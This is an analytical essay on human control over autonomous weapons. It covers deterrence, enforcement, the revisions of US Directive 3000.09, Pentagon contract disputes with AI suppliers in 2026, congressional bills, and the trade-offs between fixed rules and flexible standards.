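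Simple arithmetic separates these effects. Compared with a war in which both sides keep control, suppose mutual delegation costs each side c in accidents and other harm, saves each side s in people and equipment, and gives one side an advantage g that the other loses. One side's position changes by s + g − c and the other's by s − g − c. Both prefer restraint only if

c − s > g

If c is 3, s is 1 and g is 1, the changes are −1 and −3. Both sides lose, so a threat to respond in kind could deter either. If g rises to 3, the changes are +1 and −5, and the side with the better machines gains even if the other responds in kind. If instead the savings (s) rise to 4 and neither side gains an advantage (g is 0), both sides gain 1, and the threat deters neither. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured the real ones, but the example shows that restraint can fail even when delegation is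 bad for the two sides combined, if one of them expects to be better at it.

Governments sometimes describe the problem as though they would all prefer restraint. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who called it a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side gains by abandoning restraint but both do worse if both abandon it. A credible threat of reprisal could help in that case. But in 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI, which suggests they may see too little benefit in shared limits, or may not trust each other to keep them.

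The record in Ukraine looks more like competition than punishment. After Russia introduced the Lancet-3, a drone that could lock on to targets, Ukraine's digital minister announced in February 2024 that his country would soon have an equivalent. Early versions worked badly. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage of a Lancet-3 that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved away and hit a pile of debris. Such failures gave both armies a reason to keep pilots while engineers improved the software. There is no sign that either side offered to stop if the other did.

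A threat to respond in kind might work better at deterring a state from letting machines decide to use nuclear weapons, where a single error could be catastrophic for everyone. Sauer found almost nobody calling for machines to make that decision. An enemy could threaten to punish the loss of human control over ordinary drones in some other way, such as by bombing the factories that make them, but in a major war it is probably trying to do that already.

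### Other enforcers

Allies can see more than an enemy can. A country that supplies drones, money or intelligence can ask for flight records and withhold the next delivery if it doesn't get them. This gives Ukraine's allies considerable influence over Ukraine. But they want Ukraine to win, and they have no such influence over Russia.

Courts can act against a supplier as well as an army. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because of a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the laws of war. The Dutch Supreme Court later returned the decision to the minister. The appeals judges could rely on reports of deaths and destruction in Gaza without finding out how Israel had chosen its targets. A court would find it much harder to decide whether an operator's judgment had been "appropriate".

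Legislatures can demand records too, and some American bills would give Congress firmer limits to enforce. According to Lamberth and Scharre, James Morrow found that democracies' domestic institutions make them somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after an opponent has broken it. But he still concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". His finding concerns treaties that a country has already joined, and no treaty on autonomous weapons exists.

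Companies have less control over hardware once they have sold it. After reports that a Russian attack drone contained one of its small Jetson Orin computers, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that these were consumer products sold to students, developers and startups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke American export controls. The same type of computer had turned up in the V2U a month earlier. A company that runs its own AI model can refuse some military uses. Anthropic did so in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon then replaced Anthropic's model.

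An army's own officers are most likely to know that human control has been lost. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws that would require soldiers to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A commander without enough information to tell soldiers from civilians would have to hold fire, even if the weapon's software rated the target as valid with high confidence. Such a duty could work where a peacetime complaint procedure could not, because it applies before the strike. But autonomy also reduces the number of people whose refusal would matter. A hundred piloted drones need about a hundred pilots, any of whom might object. If the drones are autonomous, launching them may take only a technician to load the software and an officer to give the order.

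## How governments reinterpret and rewrite the standard

When enemies, suppliers and courts can do little to enforce a promise of human control, keeping the promise depends mainly on the government that made it. That government can also change what the promise requires by rewriting the text, reading the same words more loosely, or issuing new manuals and contracts that make the old text matter less. The United States is the best case to study because it has had a written standard since 2012 and has argued about it partly in public.

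### How one step makes the next more likely

Opponents of a small change often warn that it will lead to a large one. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh asked how that could happen when people who accept the first step remain free to refuse the second. He described several ways one decision can make a later one more likely. At least three apply to armies.

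One is cost, because a first purchase can make the next step cheaper. Volokh imagined a city that installs cameras on its streets. Voters who would never have paid for a system that records everyone and recognises faces might agree to add those functions once the city owns the cameras. An army may likewise buy drones with cameras, onboard computers and a library of targets just to help pilots in the last seconds of an attack. It has then already paid for most of what a drone needs to find and attack targets without a human operator.

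A decision can also change attitudes, because many people take official approval as evidence that something is acceptable. An officer who joins after the army has started using such drones may never think of them as an exception. People also tolerate small changes because opposing each one takes time and makes the objector look unreasonable. A legislator who would fight a plan for eight-hour searches may not hold a hearing about adding five minutes.

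In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how careful people can slide in this way. In November 1981, the American space shuttle's second flight returned with hot-gas damage to a rubber seal in a booster rocket. The design did not allow for such damage, but engineers studied it, concluded that enough of the seal remained, and accepted the risk. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, and they came to accept more of it. In 1985 a manager formally restricted launches because of the seals, then waived the restriction before every flight. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

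Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and never knowingly chose to break a rule. They had also read too much into their successes. The programme had completed 24 flights before Challenger's last, but even if each flight had carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 62 per cent.

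A drone unit could make the same mistake with less chance of noticing it. If its drones overrun a fifteen-minute limit by five minutes and nobody reports any harm, twenty minutes will start to look safe. NASA could inspect the seals on the boosters it recovered, but a commander whose drones strike behind enemy lines may hear of no mistakes because nobody there reports to him.

Slope arguments fail when no such mechanism exists. If jamming would have led an army to adopt autonomous drones anyway, refusing the first step would only have delayed them. The slide may also stop where the next step is different in kind, as it did in Vietnam, where American troops used tear gas but did not go on to use lethal gas. Sometimes the first step weakens the case for the next, because an army whose piloted drones can finish an attack under jamming has less need for drones that choose their own targets. Rejecting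 every change because of where it might lead also means rejecting improvements.

### From the 2012 directive to the 2023 revision

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Its guidelines were meant to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. It already contained the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let the services build weapons that select their own targets, subject to senior review. The directive never required a human to choose every target, so critics who accuse later governments of abandoning that rule are mistaken.

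The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and noted that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. Another official described it as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. The new version added ethical principles for AI, a working group and a flowchart of the decisions officials must make before approving a weapon. Breaking Defense later reported that experts found these additions helpful and saw no major new limits in them.

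Most of the changes fit that description. The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon refers to an "operator" where the 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", but the requirement stayed the same because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

A more important change widened the exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons. In 2012 it covered weapons defending crewed ships, vehicles and bases, and the 2023 text added those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. These weapons may still select only equipment as targets, and protecting an expensive uncrewed boat from a missile raises little concern. But the armed forces plan to buy far more uncrewed vehicles than crewed ones, so the number of exempt weapons will grow with the fleet. Few people outside the Pentagon would have fought over this clause, which is the kind of small change that Volokh thought people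 tolerate.

### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Under the order, suppliers could not set limits stricter than the law.

For autonomous weapons, "lawful" may be a looser limit than "appropriate", although it sounds firmer. No American statute requires a person to approve each target. The directive is department policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

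Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further and argued that a January memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment. That now seems too strong, because Liang described the requirement as established policy that summer. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still treated the 2023 version of the directive as the rule on 16 September, after a congressional hearing on military AI. The January orders seem to have changed the department's priorities and contracts but not the directive.

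The contracts led to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Pentagon had signed a $200 million agreement with the company in July 2025, according to CBS News. When the department asked for new terms in early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled the agreement and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might carry out sabotage. Anthropic sued, alleging that the government was punishing it for protected speech.

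Anthropic's line covered only weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement, so a weapon whose operator had thirty seconds to veto each strike might have been acceptable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might prove vital to national defence but that current AI models were too unreliable to control them. The company's objection could therefore lapse if the models improved, but while the clause was in force, the Pentagon could not decide by itself that they had become reliable enough.

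At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, on the condition that they would not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. This condition might never apply, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for designs that allow human judgment but doesn't clearly require human control of any particular attack.

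OpenAI said the Pentagon could not loosen the clause by rewriting its policy, because the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed. The company also said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. That second limit is easier to check than any clause about human control, because it depends only on whether a model is installed on a drone. But it doesn't stop a model in a distant data centre from choosing targets for drones that can still receive messages.

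Google's terms were closer to a graded standard. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites press reports, a classified agreement of April 2026 allows "any lawful government purpose" but says the models should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. The Pentagon and Google could disagree about whether a particular drone meets that standard, and each could cite the word "appropriate" in support.

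The Fudan analysis also explains why the suppliers' terms have lost much of their force. When a military uses models from several companies at once, each has little power to enforce its own rules. A supplier that refuses a use may lose the contract to one that accepts it, and the next supplier will know this when it negotiates.

### A targeting doctrine that outsiders cannot read

While these disputes went on, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance staffs follow when they choose and approve targets. It approved the new version in April 2026, but the public learned of it only in late June, when Bloomberg reported on internal documents. Amoussou (2026), summarising Bloomberg's report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that the revision opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets.

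It is hard to establish how much larger AI's role in targeting is. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's blog post, describes the change as if it had already happened, with AI initiating strikes and commanders monitoring them and holding a veto. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by a Russian state outlet, says the doctrine considers a future move to systems in which AI initiates actions, but stresses that humans initiate them under the current rules. Sputnik has reasons to make American policy look dangerous, so its milder version is the more believable of the two.

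The summaries also differ on whether the AI would act under human "control", as in Sputnik's Chinese text, or with humans "monitoring" it, as in the blog post. Controlling an attack may require a person to start it, while monitoring one may only require noticing in time that it has gone wrong. Only the 2018 edition of the doctrine is public, so outsiders can't check which word the Pentagon used.

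Even as a plan for the future, the doctrine could make it easier to let AI initiate attacks. Staff officers train by doctrine, and companies design products around what they expect the military to want. Once both have spent a few years preparing for such AI, allowing it will take less effort and seem less strange. According to Sputnik, a spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a more ordinary explanation for Bloomberg's findings, saying that the revision followed years of study and drew on lessons from many situations.

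### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. It also attributed "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directed agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI.

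The memorandum also keeps commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI and allows agencies to adopt only systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It criticises America's rivals for showing little regard for "appropriate human oversight". But its public text never uses the phrase "human judgment". The nearest substitute is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed".

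That definition would suit office software, where someone can notice a misfiled document and put it back. For a drone that strikes a vehicle, monitoring and correction might mean calling off the attack or improving the software after the strike. An autonomous weapon could meet the second reading without giving anyone a chance to prevent a particular death. The memorandum doesn't make this definition the test for weapons specifically, but it requires the new directive to be consistent with the policy that uses the term.

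Annual reviews would allow the Pentagon to tighten a limit within a year of a bad accident, whereas it waited more than a decade between the first two versions of its directive. But yearly rewriting would also make loosening limits routine. In 2022, someone who wanted a looser limit first had to persuade the department to reopen the directive. From now on it will be open to changes every year, and opponents will have to argue against loosening each time.

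*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) suggested that the update could radically change the American approach. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona (2026) asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether anyone had studied how an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into attacking allies. He asked for answers within two weeks, but NOTUS later reported that he had not received any.

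The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon had not published a new directive by early December. It may be late, or it may have finished the update and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so even a published directive might not contain every rule. An enemy trying to learn what limits the United States observes would have to rely on the 2023 text and guess whether it still applied.

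### What "always in the loop" leaves out

Officials meanwhile assured the public that little would change. NOTUS quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires only that weapons be designed to "allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment, and officials can approve weapons with a human on the loop or out of it.

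The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch. That is true of nearly every weapon, including a landmine, so such a commitment would rule out very little. Or the official may have been describing what the armed forces have done so far. They do seem to have kept a human in the loop for offensive weapons, but warship crews have for decades been able to set the defensive Phalanx gun to fire by itself.

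Misunderstanding the current rules makes it harder to notice when they are loosened. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) guessed that the update might relax the rules for low-risk systems while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". The Pentagon has no such requirements. If the next directive also omits them, readers who believed the official may think the government has dropped a rule, and the government will be able to show that it hasn't.

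Yet the assurances might restrain the government more than the directive does. President Trump told Time magazine in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026), though he described them as decisions for a president, who can't approve every drone strike. The assurance that "a human is always in the loop" is nearly a bright line. If a journalist proved that a drone had found and attacked a target without human involvement, a spokesman would have trouble reconciling the strike with that assurance, but could much more easily defend it under the directive's phrase "appropriate levels."

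### Congress's attempt to write the standard into law

Several senators wanted to put the limits in a statute, which the Pentagon could not rewrite. According to Just Security, five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of these bills in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, and sent the draft to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9.

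Liang describes the draft in detail. It would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Neither phrase is any clearer than the directive. The more useful provisions concern the weapons themselves:

- Human operators must be able to supervise them and receive enough data to do so.
- They must include a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control.
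- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- A new database would collect failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses.

Some of these requirements would be hard to meet under jamming. If a radar-hunting munition lost its link ten minutes after launch, nobody could supervise it or take manual control for the rest of its flight. Lawyers could defend either a strict or a looser reading of the requirements in this case. The strict reading would seem to rule the munition out unless its link was very resilient. The looser one would allow it because its design permitted supervision in normal conditions and because it would destroy itself after two hours.

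A record-keeping requirement leaves less to interpretation, because people can check whether there is a record of why a weapon chose its target. Such records would also help people notice the standard gradually loosening. An investigator could compare this year's attacks with last year's and find that searches had doubled in length, even if every officer involved had considered his own search appropriate. However, a drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it hasn't already transmitted.

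The committee did not want to slow autonomous weapons down much. Its draft endorsed them, urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotic systems. The draft would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts. That same year, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's draft amendment may have expected too much of it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly, an Arizona senator, added the provision to make sure that humans kept authority over lethal force. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it would effectively override NSPM-11 by preventing the removal of humans from the "kill chain". The provision would stop the Pentagon from deleting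 the requirement of human judgment, but the Pentagon could still decide that a brief look at a list of sixty targets was an appropriate level of judgment.

The House committee approved a less detailed text that told the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the decisions to the department. ARI, which campaigned for stronger rules, complained that the House had not strengthened human oversight at all. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested instead that Congress put the revised directive into law once the Pentagon had issued it. This would protect the standard from the next rewrite, but if the Pentagon had already loosened it, Congress would make the looser version permanent.

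The House and Senate had not published a final text by early December. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include firm limits in the bill. Congress usually finishes the bill in December, so some of the Senate's provisions may still become law.

The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together by October 2027. A new command like this needs a statute, but if Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to an internal memo of 30 November reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly. Once thousands of people work there, the Pentagon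 will have a large office whose success depends on using more autonomy, and no office of similar size with a stake in limiting it.

### Erosion or adaptation

Critics can read this history as a weakening of the standard. Within six months in 2026, the Pentagon told suppliers to drop their own limits, punished one that refused, approved a doctrine that anticipates AI initiating attacks, and received orders to rewrite its main safeguard for the sake of speed. Officials could defend each act as consistent with existing policy, and none removed the words "appropriate levels of human judgment."

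Horowitz, who managed the 2023 revision and has since left the Pentagon, gives a calmer account. He told NOTUS that his team wrote the directive to suit technologies that did not exist yet, so an update would not necessarily weaken it. He also trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, because commanders do not want drones that might hit their own troops. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, expects any AI policy to be out of date within six months and wants the rules to take account of what enemies are doing.

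Volokh's mechanisms explain less of the erosion in 2026 than the word "slope" suggests. The new administration said openly that it wanted to adopt AI faster, and there is little evidence that the 2012 directive or the 2023 clarification led to that choice. But the graded standard made the choice easier, because the United States could change course without leaving a treaty or admitting that it had lowered its standard. Finland and Poland, by contrast, had to announce that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

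Horowitz's confidence in the armed forces is reasonable where their own troops are at risk, but less so for foreign civilians, whose deaths an army may never learn about. He also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law.

Counting changes would not settle which account is right, because software that kept improving could justify loosening the rules every time. Five loosenings in a row would suggest only that the direction was not random, since such a run would happen by chance once in 32 times if revisions were as likely to tighten the rules as to loosen them.

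Error rates would be better evidence. In the earlier example of a drone hunting for vehicles, a fifteen-minute search produced 0.125 false matches on average when the software mistook 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets. If better software cut that share to 0.25 per cent, the army could search for an hour with the same expected harm:

10 × 1 × 5 × 0.0025 = 0.125

An army that lengthened the search to an hour after measuring such an improvement would be adapting the standard. If it did so while the share was still 1 per cent, or without measuring it, the expected number of false matches would rise to 0.5, and the standard would have eroded even if every officer still called the search appropriate. The army would have to measure the share where the drones are used in combat, because an improvement on a test range may not carry over to a real town.

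A department's response to mistakes would also help show whether it was adapting its standard or letting it erode. If it was adapting, it should sometimes tighten its rules after an accident and keep them tight when the next campaign begins. Investigating, expressing regret and then returning to the old pace would suggest erosion, as would frequent or increasingly long waivers for urgent military need.

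The public evidence so far is mixed and limited. Palantir added checks to the Maven targeting system after the strike on the school in Minab, which looks like adaptation. But the Pentagon had already cut the staff who looked for such mistakes, and the proposed cut to its testing office would make it harder to measure whether its weapons had improved. The Pentagon has published no error rates for these weapons or targeting systems.

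The Pentagon could give outsiders a simpler test by publishing, every year, whether the same hypothetical attacks would meet its standard. One might be a two-hour search for radars near a town, and another a list of sixty targets that one officer approves in an hour. If an answer changed from no to yes, the department would have to explain what had improved. NSPM-11's annual reviews would be a good time to do this, but the memorandum doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the results.

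## Fixed rules proposed in place of flexible standards

A fixed rule would make it harder for a government to loosen human control without admitting it. But lawyers often prefer standards for good reasons, some of which apply to war.

### The case for standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law's requirements are worked out. Lawmakers who set a speed limit do this before anyone drives. If they only forbid driving at an unreasonable speed, a court mostly decides afterwards what that means. A speed limit takes more effort to write, but drivers and judges can apply it with little thought. Kaplow concluded that rules suit frequent, similar conduct and standards suit rare or varied conduct.

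Counting only effort, a rule is worth writing if

number of decisions > extra effort of writing the rule ÷ effort saved per decision

If a numerical limit took 50,000 more hours to negotiate than a word like "appropriate", but saved an officer five minutes of legal thought per attack, the time saved would equal the extra negotiating time after 600,000 attacks. An army that launched 5,000 drones a day would reach that number in four months, while one that fought a few small campaigns might never reach it. On this reasoning, rules should be most useful in a major war, provided that the attacks resemble one another.

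A flexible standard can cover weapons its drafters never imagined. The 1899 gas declaration applied only to projectiles, so it did not cover the cylinders used at Ypres, but a ban on needlessly cruel weapons might have covered both. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) makes a similar argument for a general duty of meaningful human control. The duty would govern the use of force rather than particular machines, so negotiators would not have to foresee every invention. But someone still has to apply the standard to each new weapon. In 1915 Germany could have argued that chlorine was no crueller than shellfire, as some defenders of gas did after the war, and no court could have settled the question in time.

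Standards are also harder to evade through their wording. Duncan Kennedy, another American legal scholar, pointed out in 1976 that a rule lets a bad man "walk the line", doing harm just outside it without penalty. Under a standard, a judge can consider the harm itself. In war, however, that judgment comes very late. Croatian artillery shelled the town of Knin in August 1995. In 2011, trial judges in The Hague treated shells that had landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. Appeals judges rejected the 200-metre figure in 2012 because nothing in the evidence supported it, so seventeen years after the shelling, gunners still had no figure for how far from a target was too far. The appeals judges acquitted two generals by three votes to two.

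Practice can make a standard more definite without a court ruling. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive", but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq American commanders needed Washington's approval for any strike likely to kill 30 or more civilians. This threshold didn't define what was lawful. Practice can also make a standard more permissive. Yuval Abraham's sources said that in Gaza the Israeli army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, although it had previously accepted none for targets of that rank. The army replied that it assessed each strike individually.

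Finally, states under pressure may still partly follow a flexible standard when they would abandon a rigid rule. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. The rule was clear, and dozens of states accepted it. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. A duty to take whatever care circumstances allowed might have saved some sailors. But the rule against gas was just as rigid, and it survived several isolated breaches in the same war. The main difference was probably the danger of complying, since a submarine that surfaced to rescue a crew could easily be sunk itself.

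### No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons

The most widely accepted fixed rule is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it when they met in Lima in November 2024, and Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither statement, and neither is a treaty.

According to Liang, the US Senate committee's draft of the 2026 defence bill would categorically prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The draft does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

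A 2024 American policy covers more than the Senate's wording but is less clear. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes it as requiring a human in the loop for "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" seems to include the systems that warn of an attack, where a false alarm would begin. But officials would have to judge which actions are "critical". The Senate's wording requires no such judgment because it covers only the last step, so a president could obey it while relying entirely on a computer's warning.

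The rule is easier to accept for a country whose missile submarines would survive a surprise attack, because it has time to wait for a human decision. A country that fears losing its leaders and its missiles in the first strike has more reason to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. In David Hoffman's account, if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. The designers considered a version without the officers and rejected it. Perimeter arguably complied with the rule, because a human would have made the final decision, but he would have relied on a machine's evidence that his country had been destroyed.

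An enemy would have little chance of detecting a breach of human control before the missiles were launched. If one side openly automated its launches, it could propose "only in retaliation" as a new limit. That limit is easy to understand but not very reassuring, since a computer could mistake a false alarm for an attack.

### No autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC wants states to prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile, the stored pattern it compares with its sensor readings, represents a person. A weapon could still attack a tank with soldiers inside, because its target profile would represent the tank.

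The ICRC argues that a machine that targets people is likely to attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that police forces, criminals or terrorists might acquire it. Human Rights Watch objects on moral grounds that such a weapon reduces a person to data such as weight, heat or sound. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called the machine targeting of humans a "moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 3 December the ICRC's blog renewed the call for a ban in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

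Governments have been less willing to support such a ban, and the text that the CCW's experts adopted in September 2026 does not contain one. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* calls the ban critical for protecting civilians but says states are unlikely to agree on it soon. The United States and Russia, which have resisted any binding rules, will probably not accept it.

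A few years ago, armies would have given up very little by accepting the ban. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. But in Ukraine, soldiers often advance on foot in twos and threes, and piloted drones hunt them individually. An army whose drones could do this without a pilot when signals are jammed would give up a great deal by accepting the ban.

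The wording also revives an older dispute over anti-personnel mines, because it closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of them. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have decided that they might need anti-personnel mines, so they could hardly accept the same words in a new treaty unless it exempted mines.

Small vehicles would be difficult to classify. Russian assault troops often ride motorcycles, and a drone designed to detect motorcycles would target an object in order to kill its rider. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty disagree over a similar case, anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a passerby can set them off. The ICRC's other proposal, to allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, would protect most motorcycles, but states would have to decide whether a pickup truck with a machine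 gun bolted to it qualifies as military by nature.

A state that wanted to break the ban could start where no civilians live. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, mentions automatic systems that target people at borders. A second limit could allow such systems only within a fenced and mined border strip, which is a fairly natural boundary that an enemy might accept. The next proposal would be to allow them "only near the front", and nobody could say exactly where the front ends.

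### A human decision for every target

The simplest version of this rule requires a person to pick out each target before a weapon attacks it. Because the rule governs attacks rather than weapons, an army could keep a drone capable of choosing its own targets as long as a person chose each one.

American officials have come close to promising this. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, said, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision." He made an exception for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare, and warned that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate. By 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, had told a newspaper that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision (quoted in DiNapoli).

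How much the rule weakens an army depends heavily on jamming. Suppose a drone hits half the time once a pilot has picked a target, and an autonomous drone finds and hits a proper target one time in five. If the radio link lasts long enough for the pilot to choose on 80 per cent of flights, piloted drones hit on 40 per cent of flights and autonomous ones on 20 per cent, so the rule doesn't reduce hits. If the link lasts that long on only 10 per cent of flights, piloted drones hit on 5 per cent, and an army that keeps the rule needs four times as many drones to score the same number of hits. The two kinds do equally well when the link lasts long enough on 40 per cent of flights. Drones controlled through an optical fibre avoid radio jamming, but the fibre limits their range. Chang (2025) notes in *Taming the Terminator* that authorising each engagement may also sacrifice the speed that makes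 AI attractive. Against incoming missiles, the delay alone makes the requirement unworkable.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that "human in the loop" is not a clear rule because whether someone is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will follow a human pilot's general instructions, which one official compared to calling plays in American football. If one of these aircraft breaks off to deal with a threat to the pilot, it is unclear whether the pilot is in the loop. DiNapoli would replace "human in the loop" with meaningful human control, established at several stages of a weapon's development and use.

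His criticism is stronger against the slogan than against a rule that a person must pick out the particular object. The pilot in his example did not pick out the threat, so that attack would break the rule. The Mine Ban Treaty already makes a similar distinction. Human Rights Watch explains that it prohibits mines that a victim sets off but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there. Some mines can be set off by either a soldier's switch or a tripwire, and the treaty forbids only their use with a tripwire.

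A rule that a person must pick out each target is harder to apply to groups. A pilot who circles five tanks on a screen has probably picked out each of them, but an officer who approves a list of sixty buildings probably has not. Even if the rule required a separate decision for each object, a careless officer could approve all sixty one by one without examining them.

An army that gives up this rule has an obvious fallback, which is to let the weapon attack unless a person vetoes the target. It could present the change as small, since a person would still be watching. If the enemy did the same, both might keep to that weaker rule for a while, but a person couldn't veto an attack by a drone whose communications were jammed.

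### Numerical caps on time and area

A cap might bar any weapon from searching for targets for more than 30 minutes, or over more than 10 square kilometres, without a new human decision. The ICRC wants such limits but gives no figures in its position paper or working paper, and the United States prefers to leave the limits to the commander.

Treaties have used such numbers before. In 1907 governments prohibited drifting sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. The CCW's revised mine rules of 1996 require that at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines an army scatters from a distance destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still work after 120 days. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions only if each submunition detects and attacks a single object and can destroy and deactivate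 itself. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which work in this way, as autonomous weapons, so the treaty has in effect set a numerical limit on one kind of autonomous weapon.

The difficulty is to find a number that suits different places. In the earlier example, a drone searched 10 square kilometres an hour and mistook 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets. If an army accepts a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match, the longest search it can allow is

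−ln(0.9) ÷ expected false matches per hour

| Place | Civilian vehicles per square kilometre | Expected false matches per hour | Longest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.05 | 0.005 | 21 hours |
| Farmland | 5 | 0.5 | 13 minutes |
| City | 500 | 50 | 8 seconds |

A worldwide cap of 13 minutes would prohibit a fairly safe search in the desert but permit one in the city that could be expected to produce more than ten false matches. Lawyers prefer standards for varied conduct because fixed rules create this kind of mismatch. Negotiators could set a separate cap for each kind of place, but officers would then dispute where the farmland ended and the city began.

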